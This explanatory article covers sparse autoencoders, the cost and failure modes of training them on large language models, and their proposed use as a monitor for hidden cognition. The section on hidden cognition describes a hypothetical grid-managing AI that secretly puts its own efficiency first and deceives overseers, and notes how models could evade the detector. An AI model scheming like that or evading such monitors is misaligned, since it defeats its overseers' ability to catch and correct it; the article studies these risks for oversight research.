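# Why sparse autoencoders are hard to implement well on frontier language models, and what that means for detecting hidden cognition

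## What a sparse autoencoder is and why it was proposed for detecting hidden cognition

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a short list of active units. If the training goes well, each unit corresponds to a concept that a person can name. Researchers mostly train SAEs on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people can't interpret the raw numbers inside those models. For one word of text, an SAE might turn several thousand of these numbers into a few dozen active units for concepts such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "security flaw in code".

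In 2024 Paul Colognese proposed using lists of this kind to detect when an AI system is working on something it does not show. For example, if "bioweapons" appeared on the list while an assistant was booking a holiday, that would be a reason to investigate. He could not test the idea, because he knew of no good SAEs for models capable of the behaviour that worried him. How serious that obstacle was, and whether it remains, depends on how SAEs work.

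### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes an activation for each token, which is a vector (a list of numbers) of some fixed length d. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. To train an SAE, researchers pick one site in the language model under study (the subject model), such as the residual stream after the twentieth layer. They then run a large body of text through the subject model and record the activation at that site for each token.

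Choosing a site involves some guesswork. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They chose the residual stream halfway through the network, partly because it has fewer dimensions than the alternative they considered and so takes less compute to process, and partly because they expected to find abstract concepts there. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI recorded GPT-4 five sixths of the way through, at a point that should hold many concepts without being specialised for predicting the next token. In both cases the SAE covers one site, so whatever the model computes elsewhere appears in the list only if it affects the residual stream at that point.

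An activation usually can't be read by working out what each of its numbers responds to, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic and usually explain it by superposition.

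Superposition builds on the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a model stores each concept, or feature, as a direction in activation space, and the further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are *nearly* at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use those extra directions to store more features than they have dimensions.

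In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues showed that this happens in at least some networks. They trained tiny networks on artificial data whose features they knew in advance. One network had to fit five features of differing importance into two dimensions. When the features were active much of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When features were rarely active, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions.

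The more rarely two features are active together, the less damage it does to store them in the same dimension. Suppose two features f₁ and f₂, which are never negative, are stored as a single number h = f₁ − f₂. As long as only one feature is active at a time, h determines both exactly, because a positive h equals f₁ and a negative h equals −f₂. If both are active at strength 1, h is zero, the same as if neither were active. Researchers call this interference. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, report that as two features in one dimension become sparser, a decoder with a cut-off at zero recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

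In larger spaces, the width a layer needs also depends on how the features are read. Recovering every combination of active features with one linear map requires a width that grows almost with the square of the number active at once. Sparse optimisation, which searches for the shortest list of features that accounts for the vector, can work with a width that grows roughly in proportion to that number. An SAE uses a linear map followed by a simple cut-off, which is somewhere between the two methods, so the guarantees for full sparse optimisation may not apply to it.

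A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, though. Shi and colleagues note that feature directions at right angles to each other also produce such neurons if they aren't aligned with the neuron axes. Some researchers also dispute how much of a real model the superposition hypothesis captures, but the case for SAEs still relies on it.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If an activation is the sum of a few feature directions out of very many, then reading it means finding out which few. An SAE learns to do this from the activations alone, and nobody tells it in advance which concepts to look for. Its first layer, the encoder, takes an activation x of length d and computes n strengths, with n much larger than d:

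z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

E is a matrix with one row for each of the n units, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The units are called latents, and z holds their strengths. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation by adding up the latents' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = Dz + b

Every column of D is the direction of one latent in activation space, and all the columns together make up the dictionary. Training adjusts E, D, b and c so as to make a loss as small as possible:

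loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term measures the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the active latents fail to reconstruct. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' strengths multiplied by λ. Shu and colleagues explain that without a penalty, the SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything in it. A high λ leaves few latents active but gives a poor reconstruction. Lowering it improves the reconstruction but eventually leaves too many latents active to interpret. In the penalty, Templeton and colleagues also multiply each strength by the length of its latent's direction. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

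Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of latents active on one token, low. But a count changes in whole-number jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training, which is why they use the L1 penalty instead. Because this penalty grows with a latent's strength even when that strength is correct, the SAE underestimates it. Suppose one latent of unit length could rebuild an activation exactly at strength 2.0, and λ is 0.4. The loss is then (2.0 − z)² + 0.4z, which is smallest at z = 1.8, so the SAE represents the right concept at nine tenths of its true strength.

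Gao and colleagues removed the penalty altogether. Their TopK version computes all the strengths, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(E(x − b)), with loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

With TopK, the researcher sets L0 directly by choosing k, and nothing pushes the strengths towards zero. At the same L0, TopK SAEs rebuilt activations more accurately than ReLU SAEs, and the difference grew with the size of the SAE.

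Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Templeton and colleagues call the latents "features", as does much of the literature. Keeping the terms separate is safer, because a feature is something the subject model represents, while a latent is something the SAE has learned, and whether any given latent matches a feature is an open question.

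### A dictionary with three latents

A dictionary small enough to check by hand shows how this works and how it can go wrong. Suppose activations have two dimensions, and a TopK SAE has three latents with k = 1. For simplicity, the offsets are zero and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, so a latent's strength is the dot product of its direction with the activation. The labels are invented.

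| Activation | "hotel booking" (1, 0) | "virus" (0, 1) | "travel vaccination" (0.6, 0.8) | Rebuilt activation | Squared length lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2 | 1.6 | **2.0** | (1.2, 1.6) | 0% |
| (1.2, 0.5) | **1.2** | 0.5 | 1.12 | (1.2, 0) | about 15% |

For the activation (1.2, 1.6), the value for "travel vaccination" is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.0, the highest of the three. Multiplying its direction by 2.0 reproduces the activation exactly.

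The SAE does worse on the activation (1.2, 0.5). "Hotel booking" scores highest at 1.2, so the SAE rebuilds (1.2, 0). The missing piece is (0, 0.5), whose squared length is 0.25, or about 15% of the whole activation's 1.69. That 15% is the entire "virus" part, so an overseer who reads the list sees only "hotel booking".

Increasing k doesn't solve this by itself. With k = 2, this SAE would keep "hotel booking" and "travel vaccination", count the overlap between their directions twice, and reconstruct the activation as roughly (1.87, 0.90), which is off by 36%. (Real SAEs train the encoder separately from the decoder, so they can correct for some of this.) Adding latents would reduce the error. A fourth latent pointing along (1.2, 0.5) would eliminate it for that activation, and one could keep adding latents until every direction had its own. But Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely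 wide SAE with k = 1 would reconstruct everything perfectly and still be uninformative. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee that the latents are the model's own concepts.

The rebuild in the top row is perfect, but its label could still be wrong. The activation (1.2, 1.6) also equals 1.2 units of "hotel booking" plus 1.6 units of "virus". The SAE picks "travel vaccination" because it can use only one latent. An L1 penalty would favour the same answer, since the penalty is smaller for a total strength of 2.0 than for 2.8. The shorter explanation will usually be right, and such exact coincidences should be far rarer in thousands of dimensions, with directions well spread out, than in two. But if a model really did combine a hotel booking with a virus, the SAE would give that activation the harmless label here.

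### Hidden cognition

Colognese became interested in this because of a gap in oversight. In *Hidden Cognition Detection Methods and Benchmarks*, a 2024 post on the online forum LessWrong, he describes an AI as performing hidden cognition if it is solving some task in order to produce an output, and an overseer who looks only at its inputs and outputs can find no evidence of this. He then breaks this into two properties: at some point the AI produces an outcome that results from its earlier computation, and nobody could have predicted that outcome beforehand by overseeing the AI's external behaviour.

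His example is an AI that manages a city's energy grid and starts to put its own operational efficiency ahead of the city's energy needs. It works out that its overseers would object and pursues the goal in secret, and they find out only when problems arise. This is scheming, in which an AI deliberately deceives its overseers while planning something they would stop.

As Colognese notes, the definition covers much more than scheming. It includes the ordinary computation a transformer does between reading a prompt and producing the next token. A chatbot preparing to add an animal fact to its answer about rainbows fits the definition as well as a saboteur does. Detecting hidden cognition therefore shows that more is going on than the behaviour reveals, but someone still has to work out whether it is harmful. The definition also depends on the overseer, because one with better behavioural tests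 can predict more outcomes in advance, and less of the same model's computation then counts as hidden.

Hidden cognition, by definition, does not show in a model's behaviour, so a detector has to look at the internals. The most thorough approach would be to reverse-engineer the whole algorithm that the network runs, but nobody knows how to do that for an arbitrary large model. A much easier approach is to use a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to spot one chosen property in the activations. A follow-up experiment by another researcher, *An experiment on hidden cognition*, used probes. However, the benchmark post suggests that a fair test might forbid fitting the detector to known cases of hidden cognition, because the overseer may have no similar cases to learn from when a new kind first emerges after a model's release.

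An SAE avoids this in principle. It learns its dictionary from ordinary unlabelled text, before anyone has decided which risks to look for, so it might reveal a concept that no one had considered.

### Anomalous concept detection

Colognese called his method anomalous concept detection. The overseer starts with SAEs trained on the subject model's residual stream and a label for each latent. Each label is a short description of what the latent responds to, usually written by another language model. As the subject model works on its task, the SAEs encode its activations at every token, and the overseer collects the labels of the active latents.

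A judge, more likely an AI assistant than a person, then receives the list along with an account of what the model appears to be doing, based on its visible behaviour and any reasoning it has written out. The judge looks for entries that do not belong. If the model is arranging a trip from the United States to Italy, "plane", "Rome" and "money" would be expected, while "photosynthesis" or "deep-sea biology" would be surprising. An entry such as "off-switch" would be more alarming in a task that has nothing to do with switches. If the judge raises a flag, the overseer intervenes before the outcome occurs, in the extreme case by shutting the model down.

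In practice that list would be very long. At just under 300 active latents per token, as on Claude 3 Sonnet, a 1,000-token answer would yield up to 300,000 entries from a single site. According to the proposal, checking them all may take a lot of computation, but shortcuts are possible. Each shortcut, such as ignoring weakly active latents, could miss the one entry that reveals hidden cognition.

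The procedure assumes that any system solving a task has to represent concepts relevant to that task and tends not to use irrelevant ones. Colognese presents this as an intuition worth checking. The procedure also requires that the concepts show an overseer what kind of task the system is working on, and that they translate into human terms. Alignment researchers discuss the translation requirement as ontology identification.

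He raised several objections to his own method, and the most practical is that relevance is a matter of degree. An AI whose job is to protect people may well use the concept of bioweapons when working out how to prevent them. A travel assistant has good reason to consider viruses if the destination requires vaccinations. A strict judge will raise many false alarms over cases like these, while a lenient one will miss real problems. Researchers have to measure how bad this trade-off is, because they can't work it out from first principles.

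The translation into human terms may also fail, because a model might use concepts that no human has. A latent could represent such a concept correctly and still have no accurate label, which would leave the judge with nothing to compare with the task.

A concept can also be active simply because the word occurs in the prompt, without playing any part in hidden problem-solving. Templeton and colleagues, who found latents for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, warn against reading too much into them. They point out that a latent related to lying does not by itself show whether a model knows about lies, is able to lie or is actually lying. Colognese suggested removing the concept from the activation and checking whether the suspicious outcome still occurs. If it does, the concept probably played no part in causing it. This test works well in an experiment, where the outcome is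 harmless and repeatable. It is much less useful to an overseer who must decide now whether to stop a model, since the outcome is what the overseer wants to prevent.

The objection that limits the method most is that if developers keep choosing models that set off no alarms during training, they may end up with models that still carry out hidden tasks, but use only concepts that suit the task they appear to be doing. Colognese thought this restriction would make some hidden tasks much harder without ruling all of them out. He concluded that the method would probably not work on a sufficiently capable deceptive model, but might be useful as one part of a scheme for overseeing systems at or below human level.

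### What the method was waiting for

All of this was still theory in 2024. Colognese wrote that SAEs needed more work before they would work well on large or frontier models (the most capable of their day), especially those capable of hidden cognition. Until then, he could not benchmark his method. The largest open model with trained SAEs that he knew of was GPT-2 small, which was too weak to follow the instructions in his planned experiment. Templeton and colleagues recall that after SAEs succeeded on a one-layer transformer in 2023, a major concern was that the method might not be feasible for state-of-the-art models and so might contribute nothing practical to AI safety.

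Anomalous concept detection has four requirements that must be met at once. Someone must be able to afford a dictionary for the model in question. The dictionary must have wide coverage, meaning a separate latent for most of the model's features, or the incriminating feature may never be listed. The labels must be reliable, because the judge has little other evidence. And the subject model must be capable of hidden cognition. This last requirement makes the others harder to meet, because the models most capable of hidden cognition tend to be large, and Gao and colleagues found that a larger subject model needs a larger SAE to reach the same reconstruction error.

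## The computing cost of training on a very large model

Before an overseer can search a frontier model for out-of-place concepts, someone has to train an SAE to produce a dictionary of them. Researchers first run the subject model over billions of tokens and record its activations at one site. They then store the activations, shuffle them and train the SAE on them. Each additional site needs its own activations and its own SAE. One person with one GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI workloads) can do all of this for a small model, but every step is an engineering problem for a very large one.

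### Collecting and storing activations

Larger models represent more concepts and draw finer distinctions, so their SAEs need more training text. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, puts the requirement at tens of millions of tokens for small models and billions for the largest. Goodfire wanted activations for 3 billion tokens from a single layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). At 100 tokens per second, collecting them would have taken about a year.

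To go faster, Goodfire adapted an inference server, software that AI companies use to answer many users at once. These servers keep their GPUs busy by mixing tokens from different texts in one batch and cutting long texts into chunks, so the activations come out jumbled. Goodfire's version copied each batch of activations into spare GPU memory. Separate processes then moved the batch to disk and regrouped the activations by text while the model kept running. The work also went faster because the model only had to process existing text, which it can do many tokens at a time, rather than generate new text.

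Ten machines with eight GPUs each finished the job in six hours, with each machine processing 14,000 tokens per second. At that speed, they would take a little over three days to process 40 billion tokens, the amount Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4. Running the subject model is therefore not the main obstacle, even at a trillion parameters.

The activations take up far more space than the text. A token is one whole number, while its activation is d numbers, which occupy 2d bytes at 16 bits each. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on every layer of Google's small open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They stored each activation in 32-bit numbers, which doubles the space, and needed about 110 terabytes for 8 billion tokens from one site of the larger model. The whole project filled about 22 petabytes (22,000 terabytes).

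They stored the activations because they wanted to retrain SAEs with different settings, and they calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than running the subject model again. The alternative is streaming, which means training on each batch of activations as it is produced and then discarding it. Streaming makes more sense for a team that is short of disk space or already knows which settings it wants.

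Stored activations also have to reach the chips fast enough. An SAE has only two layers, so each training step is short, and the chips sit idle if the disks can't keep up. Lieberum and colleagues needed to read more than a gigabyte per second to train one SAE on the 9B model at full speed. They trained several SAEs per site, so they put servers between the disks and the training jobs to let many jobs share one read of the data.

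### Shuffling

Activations leave the model in the order of the text, so neighbouring ones tend to come from the same document. An SAE trained on them in that order could learn patterns that depend only on the order. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes how shuffling the activations to prevent this became a bottleneck. The company's first datasets fitted on one GPU and were trivial to shuffle, but by its 2023 work on a one-layer transformer, it had 100 terabytes.

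Its early method for large datasets split the shuffle into separate jobs, each of which read the entire dataset and wrote out its own share of the shuffled result. This took hours at first, and later took days. In the replacement, each job reads only its own slice of the data, shuffles it and splits it among, say, 100 files. Together, the first files from all the jobs contain the first hundredth of the final order, which still needs shuffling. Each pass makes the remaining shuffles 100 times smaller, until each fits in one machine's memory. With machines that hold 100 gigabytes in memory, two passes can shuffle 10 terabytes and three can shuffle a petabyte.

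Shuffling all the activations together may be unnecessary. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled only within buckets of about a million activations. They suspected that a perfect shuffle would not improve the results much, but did not test this.

### What one dictionary costs

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Multiplying an activation of length d by a matrix with n rows takes nd multiplications and about as many additions, or 2nd FLOP. Without any shortcuts, training an SAE on one token takes six products of this size. In the forward direction, the encoder computes the strengths and the decoder rebuilds the activation. In the backward direction, the training algorithm computes gradients for the decoder's weights, the strengths, the encoder's weights and the encoder's input. For T training tokens, this gives:

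compute = 12 × n × d × T FLOP

storage at 16 bits = 2 × d × T bytes

As a hypothetical case, take a subject model with 80 layers and a width d of 8,192. The SAE has 16.8 million latents and trains on 40 billion tokens, which is about what Gao and colleagues used. (OpenAI has not published GPT-4's width, so these numbers do not reconstruct the company's actual bill.)

| | Formula | One site | 80 sites |
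|---|---|---|---|
| SAE parameters | 2nd | 275 billion | 22 trillion |
| Training compute | 12ndT | 6.6 × 10²² FLOP | 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Storage | 2dT | 655 terabytes | 52 petabytes |

Assuming a modern GPU delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second and rents for $2.50 an hour, training at one site takes about 46,000 GPU-hours and costs roughly $115,000. All 80 sites would cost about $9 million, not counting storage, failed runs and experiments with settings. A large AI company can easily pay for one site, but most university groups would struggle to.

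Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One site in the example takes 0.3% as much compute, and 80 sites take about a quarter as much. A fairer comparison is with the subject model itself. By a standard approximation, an ordinary transformer with L layers and width d has about 12Ld² parameters, or 64 billion in this example, and training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Training the subject model on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the 80 dictionaries would take about nine tenths as much.

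The number of layers cancels out of this comparison:

cost of SAEs at every layer ÷ cost of training the model = (n ÷ d) × (T ÷ model's training tokens) ÷ 6

A larger subject model does not by itself increase the compute needed to train SAEs relative to the compute used to train the model. That ratio rises if the SAE needs more latents per dimension, or if it is trained on more tokens relative to the number used to train the model.

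Memory is also a problem, because the SAE for one site has 275 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the subject model. Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every parameter. With the parameter itself and its gradient, that takes 16 bytes per parameter at 32-bit precision, or 4.4 terabytes in all. Storing this would fill at least 55 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting activations.

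Engineers therefore give each chip a slice of the latents. In a TopK SAE, the k strongest latents could be on any of the chips, so the chips have to compare candidates for every token before decoding. Gao and colleagues split their 16-million-latent SAE 512 ways and capped the number of candidates from each chip. They could not use pipeline parallelism, a common method for large language models that puts different layers on different chips, because an SAE has so few layers. Giving each group of chips a full copy of the SAE and a different part of the data scales badly. Lieberum and colleagues point out that the copies would have to exchange gradients for every parameter at each step.

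Labeling the latents takes more computing after training, because nobody can label a latent without seeing what activates it. Anthropic's pipeline searches 100 million tokens and finds, for each of millions of latents, the tokens that activate it most strongly and a random sample of others. These examples are scattered across the dataset, so Anthropic added a separate pass to gather the activations around them.

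### How the bill grows

Gao and colleagues made the most detailed public measurements so far of how SAE training compute scales, using GPT-4 and smaller models of the same design. They found that the number of tokens an SAE needs before it stops improving grows roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents in its dictionary. Compute scales with latents times tokens, so it grows roughly as n^1.65. Doubling the dictionary therefore takes about three times as much compute, and making it ten times larger takes about 45 times as much.

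The researchers expect this pattern to break eventually. Because the number of training tokens grows more slowly than the number of latents, each latent has fewer examples to learn from as the dictionary grows. With ten times as many latents and the same k, the average latent would be active less than half as many times during training. The researchers could not test the pattern on their largest SAE because they did not have enough compute to train it until it stopped improving. The 40 billion tokens in the example above are therefore probably too few for a dictionary of that size.

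Templeton and colleagues found something similar in their scaling experiments at Anthropic. As their compute budget grew, the optimal number of latents increased somewhat faster than the optimal number of training steps.

More compute reduces the reconstruction error only slowly. Gao and colleagues fitted the error of their GPT-4 SAEs with this formula:

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^−0.084

C is the compute used to train the SAE, as a fraction of GPT-4's own training compute. An error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average activation. According to the fit, the error cannot fall below 0.09 however much compute is used, and halving the part above 0.09 takes about 3,800 times as much compute.

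The height of the floor is uncertain. A second formula from the same team, which uses the number of latents and k instead of compute, gives a floor of about 0.2 when k is 32. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise, or some other structure that a sparse list can't capture. An overseer could safely ignore noise, but uncaptured structure would be more worrying because the subject model could be using it, and a larger SAE of the same kind would not find it.

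Larger subject models need more latents to reach the same error, and Gao and colleagues found that adding latents also reduces the error more slowly for these models. This matters for the ratio above because it suggests that n may have to grow faster than d as models get larger. However, the compute needed to train an SAE depends on the subject model's width, and developers can add parameters without adding width, so a trillion-parameter model can have activations no longer than those of a model a tenth its size.

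Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that even their 34-million-latent dictionary was orders of magnitude too small to capture all the features at the one layer they studied. They wrote that finding all the features in all the layers would take much more compute than training the model took. They called this untenable and said the field had to find much more efficient algorithms.

This was a judgement, since they had no estimate of how many features there were, but the numbers above make it plausible. If the hypothetical model needed ten times as many latents at each of its 80 sites, and the n^0.65 pattern held, training the dictionaries would take 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 40 times the compute needed to train the model, and 12 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. A detector of hidden cognition needs only the features that would reveal a hidden task, but nobody knows in advance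 which those are, and rare concepts are among the most compute-intensive to cover.

### Which dictionaries exist

Google DeepMind has published large sets of SAEs that anyone can download. One of them, Gemma Scope, contains more than 400 SAEs, not counting versions of the same SAE at different levels of sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues report using over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to build it. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so the entire set took over 6 × 10²² FLOP, about as much as one site in the hypothetical case.

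*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the successor to Gemma Scope, covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's announcement (2025), it required about 110 petabytes of storage, five times as much as the original.

| Source | Subject model and parameters | Sites | Latents per SAE | Reported data and resources | Who can use it |
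|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, undisclosed | One, in the middle layer | 1 million, 4 million and 34 million | – | Anthropic |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4, undisclosed | One, five sixths of the way through | 16 million | 40 billion tokens | OpenAI, with a public viewer for the latents |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2 to 27 billion | Three per layer in the 2B and 9B models, three in total in the 27B | 16,000 to 1 million | 4 to 16 billion tokens per SAE, about 22 petabytes | Anyone |
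| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion | Three per layer | 16,000 and 256,000, with up to 1 million at four depths | About 110 petabytes, over 1 trillion SAE parameters | Anyone |
| Goodfire | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | One | – | 3 billion tokens, about 33 terabytes after compression | Goodfire, which announced no public weights |

Other SAEs for open models include Llama Scope and Goodfire's SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1. As of late 2026, the complaint that large models have no SAEs is therefore out of date.

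No dictionary in the table is large in every respect. The SAEs with tens of millions of latents each cover one site of a private model from 2023 or 2024. Google DeepMind's SAEs cover every layer, but the largest have about a million latents, and the largest subject model has 27 billion parameters. Goodfire's subject model has a trillion parameters, but Goodfire covered only one layer and used less than a tenth as many tokens as OpenAI. Models well below the frontier are therefore the best option for outside researchers who want to try anomalous concept detection at many depths.

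### What reduces the bill

The largest saving with published engineering details comes from sparsity. Of the six matrix products in a training step, five involve only the latents that are active on the token. If 100 out of 16.8 million are active, nearly all the multiplications in those five products are by zero. Gao and colleagues wrote sparse kernels, low-level chip routines that skip these multiplications. The encoder's forward product remains, because the SAE has to compute every latent's strength to find the largest. The theoretical limit is therefore a sixfold saving, and in practice the encoder's forward pass accounted for much of the remaining compute.

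A full sixfold saving would reduce the compute for the hypothetical 80 sites to about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, or 15% of the compute used to train the subject model. This would not overturn Anthropic's judgement, though, because with ten times as many latents per site, the autoencoders would still need nearly seven times as much compute as the model did.

A mixture-of-experts SAE would reduce the encoder computation that sparse kernels don't reduce. It divides the latents into groups, and a small router network picks a few groups for each token, so the encoder computes strengths only for latents in those groups. If the router picked one group out of 64, the encoder would do about a sixty-fourth of the work. Gao and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues both proposed this in 2024, but neither team reported a measured saving. The router could also cause detection to miss things, because a latent can't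 activate unless its group is picked.

Lowering numerical precision saves the most memory. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire on Goodfire's site, compares eleven combinations of precision on single layers of two small models. With 262,144 latents, storing the weights at 16 bits and Adam's running averages at 8 bits cut memory use from about 50 to 22 gibibytes and made each step 1.4 times as fast. Recomputing large intermediate results instead of storing them roughly halved memory use again but made steps 1.3 to 1.4 times slower. With both techniques, an SAE with 1,048,576 latents fitted on one 80-gigabyte GPU alongside its subject model, Gemma 2 2B.

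That million-latent run lasted only 200 steps, and chanind-goodfire measured quality only up to half that size. The run fit on one GPU, but full training would be slow. At 0.78 seconds per 4,096-token step, the 16 billion tokens that Lieberum and colleagues used for their million-latent SAEs would take about 35 days. In a model several times wider, a dictionary with the same number of latents would need several times as much memory.

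In the same experiment, SAEs trained with 8-bit running averages scored about the same as full-precision ones on a standard benchmark of 113 classification tasks. But their reconstruction error was 23 times higher on the first token of each text, which Gemma represents with an unusually large activation and which the SAEs had not seen in training. Unfamiliar tokens with small activations did not cause this problem, so the error came from the large activations, not from unfamiliarity alone. Rounding the averages up or down at random, instead of to the nearest value, reduced the error to about twice the full-precision level with almost no overhead. A team that checked only the benchmark would not have noticed that 8-bit averages had made its SAE unreliable on some inputs.

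Developers can also reuse SAEs. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues started with the original models' SAEs and continued training them on chat conversations, which they say made training converge faster than starting from scratch. This could help a company that releases new versions of a model every few months, as long as the versions are closely related.

The simplest way to save compute and storage is to train on fewer sites. Going from 80 sites to four cuts both by a factor of 20, and going to one cuts them by a factor of 80. McDougall and colleagues trained their widest SAEs at only four depths per model, between 25% and 85% of the way through. They also trained crosscoders, which are SAEs that share one set of latents across several layers and can pick up features spread over more than one layer. Crosscoders take more resources because their parameter count grows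 with the square of the number of layers, as does their compute without sparse kernels. For that reason, the crosscoders cover only the same four depths.

Training SAEs at fewer sites to save compute is risky for anomalous concept detection, because each SAE covers only its own site and the overseer has to choose the depths before knowing what kind of hidden task to expect.

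## Latents that never activate

A team that trains 34 million latents may end up with far fewer that work, because latents can stop activating early in training and never start again. Researchers call a latent dead if it does not activate on a large sample of text, commonly 10 million tokens. A dead latent takes up memory and computing time without ever adding an entry to an overseer's list.

### How a latent dies

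Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the loss. If a latent's strength is zero on a token, it adds nothing to the rebuilt activation, so changing its decoder direction would have no effect. A small change to its encoder row would usually have no effect either, because ReLU or TopK would still set the strength to zero. Both therefore get zero gradient from that token. If the latent is inactive on every token, its weights don't change, so it stays inactive.

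Latents can stop activating for several reasons. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) points out that with an L1 penalty, switching a latent off is an easy way to lower the loss. Training steps that are too large can also push a latent's strength below zero on every token. With TopK, a latent can have a positive strength on every token and still never activate, because k others are always stronger.

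In Anthropic's three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, the share of dead latents grew with dictionary size. About 2% were dead in the dictionary with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. The largest dictionary therefore had about 12 million live latents, only about 12 times as many as the smallest, although it was 34 times as large.

Some of these latents may work but rarely activate. A latent for a concept that appears once in 50 million tokens will usually count as dead on a sample of 10 million. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, suggest that training runs may also be too short to activate highly specialised latents in very large dictionaries. This matters for detecting hidden cognition because the concepts that would reveal it may well be rare.

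### The standard remedies

The earliest remedy was resampling, in which researchers periodically reset the weights of dead latents during training to point towards activations the SAE reconstructs poorly. The next remedy, ghost gradients, keeps the existing weights and uses an extra reconstruction from the dead latents to give them a gradient they would otherwise lack. Chaudhry and colleagues object that such methods add computation and do not follow from the loss the SAE is supposed to minimise.

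Gao and colleagues found two other measures important. They started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, which means that each latent's encoder row initially equals its decoder direction. A latent then responds from the start to the activations it could help to rebuild. They also added an auxiliary loss, which trains dead latents to model whatever the live ones have missed:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

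Here e = x − x̂ is the reconstruction error, ê is an attempt to rebuild that error from the strongest dead latents, and α is a small weight.

Without remedies, up to 90% of the latents died in Gao and colleagues' tests. With both remedies, only 7% were dead in the 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4. The 90% comes from separate test runs, so the two figures are not a before-and-after comparison on GPT-4. OpenAI's SAE had about 15 million live latents, more than Anthropic got from a dictionary twice the size, though Anthropic's was trained on a different model.

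### Activation outliers

The same training recipe can work well on one subject model and fail on another. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) compares TopK SAEs trained with identical settings on models of language, images, proteins and genomes. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Within ESM3, a protein model, the share of dead latents ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

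They traced much of the difference to activation outliers, which are dimensions with a large and nearly constant value on every input. Let μ be the average activation and w a latent's row in the encoder. At the start of training the offsets are zero, so the latent's strength before ReLU is:

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

Only the second term depends on the input. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on that dimension gets +10 from it on every input, so it is always active. A latent with a weight of −0.01 gets −10, which the other dimensions are too small to offset, so it is never active. The input's content determines whether a latent is active only if the latent's weight on that dimension is close to zero.

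Simon and colleagues measure the severity of outliers as γ = ‖μ‖ ÷ ‖σ‖, where σ lists how much each dimension varies. For random starting weights and a sample of 100,000 inputs, the expected share of latents whose strength is never positive is:

share dead = Φ(−4.26 ÷ γ)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula gives a dead share of about 0.001% for γ = 1, 20% for γ = 5 and 42% for γ = 20. The share levels off at 50% because about half of all random directions point away from the average activation. TopK leaves more latents dead because it keeps selecting the k latents best aligned with the average activation. With 8,192 latents and k = 64, the dead share can approach 99.2%.

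The theory held up on real activations. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of latents that never reached the top k at the start of training, and 0.82 with the share that were never positive. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that γ put all the combinations in exactly the right order.)

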